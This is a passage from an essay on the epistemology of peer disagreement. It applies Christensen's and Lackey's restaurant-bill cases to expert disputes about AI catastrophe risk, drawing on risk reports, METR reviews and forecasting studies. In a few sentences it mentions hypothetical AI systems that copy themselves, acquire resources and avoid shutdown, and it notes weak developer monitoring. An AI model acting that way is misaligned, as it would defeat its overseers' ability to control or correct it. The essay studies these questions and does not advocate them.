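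Lackey uses the term "personal information" for what I know about myself but not about you, such as that I am not depressed, exhausted or suffering side effects from medication. If I also had very high justified confidence in my belief, our disagreement is better explained by something being wrong with you than with me. I may then stop regarding you as a peer on this question and keep my belief. If I had less justified confidence, the same personal information is not enough to favor my belief over yours, and I have to revise it. The confidence has to be justified because, as Lackey points out, a rule based merely on how things seem to a person would protect bias and dogmatism.

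Besong's *Disagreeing with Confidence* quotes one of Lackey's examples in full. In it, I have lived in Chicago for fifteen years and often eat at My Thai, on Michigan Avenue. My neighbour Jack moved into the building the same weekend I did, knows the city as well as I do and sometimes runs into me there. Today he tells me that My Thai is on State Street. Lackey thinks I need not revise my belief. It isn't absolutely certain, but after fifteen years of eating there I have very strong justification for it, and I know more about the state of my own mind today than about Jack's.

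In another example, I am reading in a library with my friend Eva when I glimpse a bird through the window and hastily conclude it was a magpie. Eva, who was looking out of the same window, says nothing flew by. I can be highly confident that something did, though not that it was a magpie or even a bird, since it could have been a bat or a very large insect. Eva is denying the part I can be highly confident about, and Lackey again thinks I may stand firm. If Eva had said it was a jackdaw, we would be disagreeing about the part I had judged hastily, and Lackey's view would presumably require me to be less sure.

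Lackey is a nonconformist about the Thai restaurant and a conformist about sums done once in the head. In *What should we do when we disagree?* (2010), she argues that neither camp can explain what happens when more people join a dispute. Nonconformists face the problem of one against many. If one peer's dissent gives me no reason to revise my view, it is unclear why the dissent of many peers should, even when they reached their views separately. The same difficulty arose for Kelly's mathematician when one colleague after another rejected her proof. Conformists face the problem of many against one. They seem to give a single dissenter far too much influence when nearly all my peers agree with me.

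The first problem is serious for anyone who gives a peer no weight. The second seems to affect only a conformist who reacts to the dissenter and ignores the other diners. Suppose four diners separately get $43 and one gets $45. On the figures assumed for the ordinary dinner, giving each diner's answer equal weight makes the odds in favour of $43 nearly seven million to one.

### Careful Checking

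Lackey and Christensen conflict more directly over whether I may use my own reasoning to demote someone who disagrees with me. By 2011 Christensen had restated his requirement of independent assessment as a principle called Independence. Under this principle, when I assess another person's belief about a claim to decide whether and how far to revise my own, I should not rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief. Christensen argues that without a rule like this, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that they had all reached the wrong conclusion.

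Christensen tests Independence on a case he calls Careful Checking, based on similar examples by Lackey, Ernest Sosa and Bryan Frances. The first diner works out the shares with pencil and paper and checks the result. He then repeats the sum in a few different ways on a well-tested calculator and gets $43 every time. His friend announces $45. He saw her writing down numbers and pressing buttons, and she assures him that she worked slowly, felt clear-headed and kept getting the same answer. Many people think he should hardly lower his confidence in $43, and Christensen largely agrees.

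Sosa and Lackey think such cases refute Independence. The diner did not doubt his friend until she said $45, and he seems to find that answer suspicious only because his own work shows that the answer is $43. Sosa writes of a similar case, "Only based on our disagreement can I now demote him."

Christensen replies that the diner can reach the same verdict without using his own answer. Two competent people who had both checked a simple sum this carefully would almost never sincerely announce different results, so something strange must be going on with one of them. That person may be drunk, having a psychotic episode, only going through the motions of checking, joking, lying or running a psychological experiment. The diner knows that he isn't joking, and he can rule out most of the other possibilities for himself much more confidently than he can for his friend. Her assurances help only a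 little, because she would also give them if she were teasing him. Christensen calls what the diner knows about himself "personal information", a term he takes from Lackey and widens to cover sincerity.

The diner could have reasoned this way before he saw the bill, without using the $43 figure. His reasoning relies on facts about how he reached his answer but not on the calculation itself, so Christensen concludes that it respects Independence.

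One objection is that the diner has the same personal information when he does the sum once in his head, yet in that case he should treat the two answers as about equally likely. If his high confidence in $43 makes the difference, he may be relying on the calculation after all to dismiss his friend's answer. Christensen replies that the two cases differ in which explanations of the disagreement are still available. People often make slips in mental arithmetic without noticing, and knowing that he is sober and sincere doesn't help the diner rule out a slip of his own. Careful checking nearly eliminates slips, which leaves the strange explanations, and his personal information bears on those.

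Invented figures illustrate the effect. They exclude cases where both diners are wrong, and are based on the assumption that any slip or strange event leads to a wrong announcement.

| | Sum done once in the head | Sum checked repeatedly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each diner's chance of an ordinary slip | 1 in 20 | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the friend is joking, drunk or ill | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
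| The same chance for the first diner, given his personal information | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance, once they disagree, that the friend is the one who is wrong | Just over 50% | About 98% |

Strictly speaking, then, the diner should favour his own answer very slightly, even in the ordinary case. Christensen accepts this and says that conciliationism should be understood as allowing it.

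The same figures suggest an answer when one diner disagrees with several friends. Suppose a second friend checks just as carefully and also announces $45. The chance that both friends have independently given a wrong answer is about one in 100 million, while the chance that the first diner is wrong is one in 500,000. He should now think that he is almost certainly wrong, unless his friends planned the joke together.

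Christensen's reply seems to defeat the argument from Careful Checking. But the case doesn't support Independence either, since Lackey's view gives the same verdicts on both versions of the sum. Independence is harder to apply when I know little about the other person. Suppose a stranger tells me that the Second World War never happened. If I set aside all my evidence that it did, I may seem to have no reason left to dismiss what he says. Christensen could answer that I still know my belief rests on a huge number of separate sources, of a kind that rarely misleads people. That is plausible, but the more I say about why my sources are so good, the harder it becomes to separate facts about my reasoning from the reasoning itself.

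### Tom Grabit's twin

Lackey doesn't need to make that distinction, because she allows facts that come out during a dispute to count against the other person even when they depend on the disputed claim. Besong argues that this makes dismissal too easy. Lackey herself holds that people nearly always know more about their own condition than about anyone else's. If high justified confidence plus that knowledge is always enough to dismiss the other person's answer, then disagreement can almost never require someone to revise a belief they were justifiably very confident in.

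Besong's main counterexample adapts a case by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson. Keith sees a man steal a library book by hiding it under his coat. He identifies the man as Tom Grabit, who has often attended his classes, and when he calls out Tom's name the thief runs away. Keith's colleague Terence, who knows Tom equally well, says it wasn't Tom. Tom had told Terence that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away and that he has an identical twin, John. Terence doesn't know where John was that day. Keith was justifiably very confident that he saw Tom, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's, so on this reading of Lackey he may stay just as confident. Besong finds that implausibly dogmatic, since Keith has no good way of telling that he didn't see John.

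Lackey could reply that Keith should revise because of the new evidence about the twin, and that her view concerns only the bare fact of disagreement. Besong thinks she can't give this reply, because Lackey says her account covers ordinary disputes in which people have different evidence. Besong raises a further difficulty by continuing the story about the bird. Eva explains that engineering students have been testing holograms around the campus, including one of a bird, and that the holograms are visible only from certain angles. That should make me less sure that anything flew by. But if I have already decided that something is wrong with Eva, I can discount her report about the holograms for the same reason.

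Besong also considers an amended rule, under which a confident belief is safe only if the other person's evidence, even if all true, would not undermine it. The rule gives the right results for Keith and Eva but the wrong one for Careful Checking. In that case, the friend's evidence is that she did the sum correctly on a calculator and got $45. If that were true, the first diner would be wrong, so under the amended rule he would have to suspend judgment.

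Besong finds a milder view in the work of Michael Bergmann. On this view, confidence and personal information sometimes justify dismissing the other person's answer, but only when the most rational response is to think that person mistaken. Besong considers this more promising and allows that Lackey may really hold something like it, but he objects that nobody has said when that response is the most rational.

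Christensen's treatment of the restaurant cases gives part of the answer. A person may dismiss a peer when they can check for and rule out every likely explanation of their own error. Keith can't do this. The twin is an ordinary explanation of how he could be wrong even if nothing is the matter with him or Terence, much like an unnoticed slip in mental arithmetic. Keith's personal information can't rule it out, because being sober and attentive doesn't help anyone tell identical twins apart.

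Few disputed questions justify extreme confidence. Christensen points out that people almost never disagree about beliefs that do, such as whether a friend is sitting at the table or whether 2 + 2 = 4. In politics or philosophy, able people often misjudge the arguments while sober, sincere and paying attention, so someone who knows they are all of these things has ruled out very little of what might have misled them.

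## What does the case advise when experts disagree about AI risk?

Christensen's paper does not discuss AI, so readers have to infer its advice on AI risk from his examples. Experts disagree widely about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. A researcher who learns that an equally able colleague takes the opposite view is in roughly the first diner's position, because she must decide how far to revise her own opinion.

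A non-expert is more like a patient whose two doctors favour different diagnoses. He has no diagnosis of his own, so the advice to weigh a peer's opinion equally with his doesn't help him. He has to decide how much weight to give each doctor's opinion. This is easier in one way, since he has no reasoning of his own to be partial to, but he also has less to judge by.

Two experts who disagree about AI risk need to know how closely their dispute resembles Christensen's restaurant case. The diners had the same bill and equally good track records at this kind of arithmetic. Anyone could redo the calculation, and neither had copied the other.

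### Who has seen the bill?

The companies that build the most capable AI models hold much of the evidence about them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument rested on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that Anthropic could probably limit the harm from milder kinds.

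Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

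The two verdicts match, but the second comes with criticism of the reasoning behind the first, as if both diners had got $43 and the second had found fault with the first's working. This matters for the next model because METR's main reason for calling the risk low becomes weaker if capabilities grow, whereas good safeguards would still offer some protection.

The two parties and the public also had different evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside critic who had read only the public version would not have been their peer on that point, however good her judgment. Jurkovic and colleagues knew less than Anthropic because they worked from the internal report alone.

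Giving evaluators wider access does not necessarily help the public. Anthropic shared much more with METR for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers can see what METR concluded but can't reproduce most of its reasoning.

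Disagreement should still carry weight when the other person has somewhat less evidence. Christensen imagines that a friend and I poll different samples and get conflicting results. If her sample was a little smaller than mine, I have some reason to favour my own result, but I should still move substantially towards hers. He says the same about a friend who is slightly worse at arithmetic. Someone at Anthropic should therefore take a well-argued outside criticism seriously even if the critic has seen less evidence. How much weight the criticism deserves depends partly on how much less the critic has seen, which outsiders often can't tell.

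### Who has been right before?

The diners in Christensen's case have track records on sums much like the one they disagree about. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting human extinction, so the closest substitute is a record of predictions on other questions about the future.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, began collecting such records in 2022. Its paper *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament held from June through October 2022 with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants made forecasts and exchanged arguments over four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

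Experts and superforecasters hardly converged on AI risk. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These estimates are dated, since the participants made them before the release of ChatGPT.

Some of the shorter-range questions have since resolved. The institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

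| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are closer to one test than to four, because all the outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models improved. Someone who was right about that had a good chance of being right about all of them. Multiplying the four ratios together would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one, but this overstates the evidence for them.

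The experts did not do better on every topic. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups had almost the same accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risk. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are a reason to trust them more about the pace of AI development. They are much weaker evidence about whether the resulting systems would cause a catastrophe, and nobody can settle that question by waiting for the answer and then revising their view.

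Better track records may become available. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, planning to question them roughly every month. Their answers could eventually show who tends to be right when panel members disagree, as the diners' past disagreements did.

### When opponents disagree about everything nearby

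Elga's 2007 defence of equal weight includes the example of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible and about many connected matters, such as whether human beings have souls and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these connected matters. So before they discuss abortion, Ann considers Beth less likely than herself to be right about it, and Beth thinks the same of Ann. Neither regards the other as a peer, so equal weight does not require them to move toward each other's view.

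Elga thinks that if Ann set aside the connected questions too, she would lose so much of her outlook that there may be no fact about how reliable she would then consider Beth. The diners don't have this problem, because they can set aside one sum and still know a lot about each other's arithmetic.

Disputes about AI risk look more like Ann and Beth's dispute than like the restaurant check case. People who disagree about the risk of extinction often also disagree about how soon AI will outperform humans, whether trained systems will have stable goals, and how much to trust a long argument about something unprecedented.

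A second project by the Forecasting Research Institute offers some evidence for this. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) later described the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants were experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Over the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

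The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of the disagreement came from different longer-term expectations and general outlooks. The two sides were closer about the distant future, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

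Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found a similar pattern. Respondents fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. That could be a reason to give their opinions less weight, but they may know less because they already found the worry implausible and so had little reason to read about it.

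If Elga is right, the two sides in 2023 may have been rational to move so little. But any group whose members agree with one another about enough things could use the same excuse. Christensen's view of opponents who are not quite peers limits that excuse. If I think an opponent is somewhat less reliable than I am, I have reason to move less than halfway, but not to stay put. He thinks I should generally revise my view when others disagree, unless I have reason to believe I am in a highly privileged position. A concerned expert might have had such a reason on some technical questions, but it is hard to see how either side could have had one on the whole question of what AI will do by 2100.

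Even participants who accepted each other as peers would not have known exactly which probability to adopt, because nothing in the restaurant case favours one way of averaging over another. The midpoint between 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds, which also treats the two sides alike, gives about 1.7%.

### How many separate opinions are there?

When one diner gets $43 and the other gets $45, the two answers are equally likely. On the figures assumed for the dinner, if a third diner works out the check independently and also gets $45, that answer becomes 190 times as likely as $43, because she would reach it 95% of the time if it were right but only 0.5% of the time if it were wrong. If she copied the diner who got $45, she would have given that answer whether or not it was right, so the odds stay even.

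Usually nobody knows for certain whether an opinion is a copy. On the same assumptions, a small chance of copying makes a surprisingly large difference.

| Chance that the third diner copied | Odds in favour of $45 over $43 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 190 to 1 |
| 1% | About 64 to 1 |
| 10% | About 9 to 1 |
| 50% | About 2 to 1 |
| 100% | Even |

Opinions can fail to be independent even when nobody copies anyone else. Two diners might both misread the same smudged digit. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Agreement among a hundred Oxford graduates is therefore much weaker evidence for the distinction than agreement among a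 hundred people who each worked it out alone.

The same caution applies to signatures on statements about AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, signed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among many others. Signatories endorse a text that someone else wrote, often knowing who has already signed, and some will have become worried by reading the same few authors. The number of signatures shows how widely people hold the view, but it shouldn't be treated as a count of separate calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has contributors from universities, research institutes and companies in several countries, which makes it less likely that they all share one blind spot. But they produced the text jointly, so a reader shouldn't count each name as a separate confirmation of every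 sentence.

Saying only that "experts are divided" would be equally wrong, because it ignores how many experts hold each view. Kelly describes a world with three peers, two theists and one atheist. If all three became agnostics, the atheist's opinion would have counted for as much as the other two together. A journalist who quotes one worried researcher and one unworried researcher makes the same mistake if most researchers agree with one of them.

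A non-expert also has to decide which experts to count. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so a poll of specialists in AI risk will probably find more concern than their expertise alone would produce. A poll of all AI researchers avoids much of that problem but includes many who have hardly considered the question. The non-expert has to allow for both effects, and the disagreement literature has no formula for how much.

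### Should non-experts simply defer?

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives non-experts a strong version of conciliatory advice. Lewis argues that in most cases people should almost ignore which view they find most persuasive and adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts. He distinguishes how likely a claim seems to someone on their own judgment from how likely they should think it is after taking everyone else's judgment into account.

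Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, attacked this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks outsiders can sometimes tell that an institution will get things wrong. His main example is the Bank of Japan. Though not an economist, he judged its monetary policy far too tight. He pointed out that the bank's decision-makers stood to gain little personally from a better policy, and that some economists had argued against the existing one. He also warned that modest people spend too much effort comparing their credentials with other people's instead of studying the question and testing their judgment with predictions.

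On the first point, Yudkowsky and Christensen agree more than they appear to. Independence allows someone to discount an institution's opinion on evidence that it has bad incentives, because that evidence doesn't depend on their own view of monetary policy. The same reasoning can apply to AI. A company has a commercial interest in finding its own models safe, and a researcher who raises money to reduce AI risk has some interest in finding them dangerous. But this argument is easy to use selectively, and someone who examines only the other side's incentives is again assuming that the other side is wrong.

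In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had stretched "outside view" to cover everything from deferring to experts to loose analogies. Most of the evidence that outside views improve forecasts concerned one method, looking at how often similar events have happened. He suggested that people instead name the method they are using. This is good advice for AI risk, where people disagree about which past events are similar.

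In a 2022 piece about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, Sam Clarke asked people to say whose opinions they were deferring to. His advice fits Lewis's distinction and the case of the three diners. Suppose the third diner gets $43, hears that both friends got $45, and announces that $45 is probably right. Her revision is sensible, but anyone who counts it as a third independent calculation will be misled. Experts who conciliate can prevent this by publishing both the estimate they reached on their own and their revised estimate after hearing from colleagues.

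Lewis's advice seems the better starting point for a non-expert, because few people can find errors in technical arguments that specialists on both sides have missed. The advice works less well where the experts have no consensus to adopt, and on AI risk a non-expert still has to decide which experts deserve more weight, given their evidence, track records and independence.

### Acting and researching without confidence

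Someone who has done all this and arrived at a middling credence still has to decide what to do. Christensen's doctors cannot postpone treatment until they agree, and leaving the patient untreated would itself be a decision with consequences. Their choice should depend on how likely each diagnosis is and on how painful and effective each treatment would be.

The two compromise figures from the adversarial collaboration, 10% and 1.7%, can lead to opposite decisions. A precaution that costs one unit and halves the chance of a catastrophe costing 100 units is worth taking if that chance was above 2% to begin with. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.2% and both figures justify the precaution, though the sceptics' own 0.12% still doesn't. Two people can therefore disagree about the probability and agree on a policy, or the other way round. When a check is easy,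 a middling credence is often a good reason to do it first, as the diners would by using a calculator.

In research, too, people can act on a hypothesis without believing it. Christensen grants that overconfidence may help a field by keeping people at work on different answers, but researchers can divide the work without being overconfident. Suppose exactly one of two approaches to making AI safe is sound, with a 60% chance that it is the first and a 40% chance that it is the second. Each team working on the sound approach has an independent 50% chance of making it succeed. If two teams both work on the first approach, the chance of success is 45%, compared with 50% if they divide the work. The second team therefore does more good by working on the second approach, even though it thinks that approach is probably wrong.

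A conciliationist can therefore spend her career on AI risk while thinking a catastrophe unlikely, or work on a sceptical argument that she thinks has only a 40% chance of being sound. So an expert's choice of subject is poor evidence of her credence, and anyone counting expert opinions should ask the experts for their credences.
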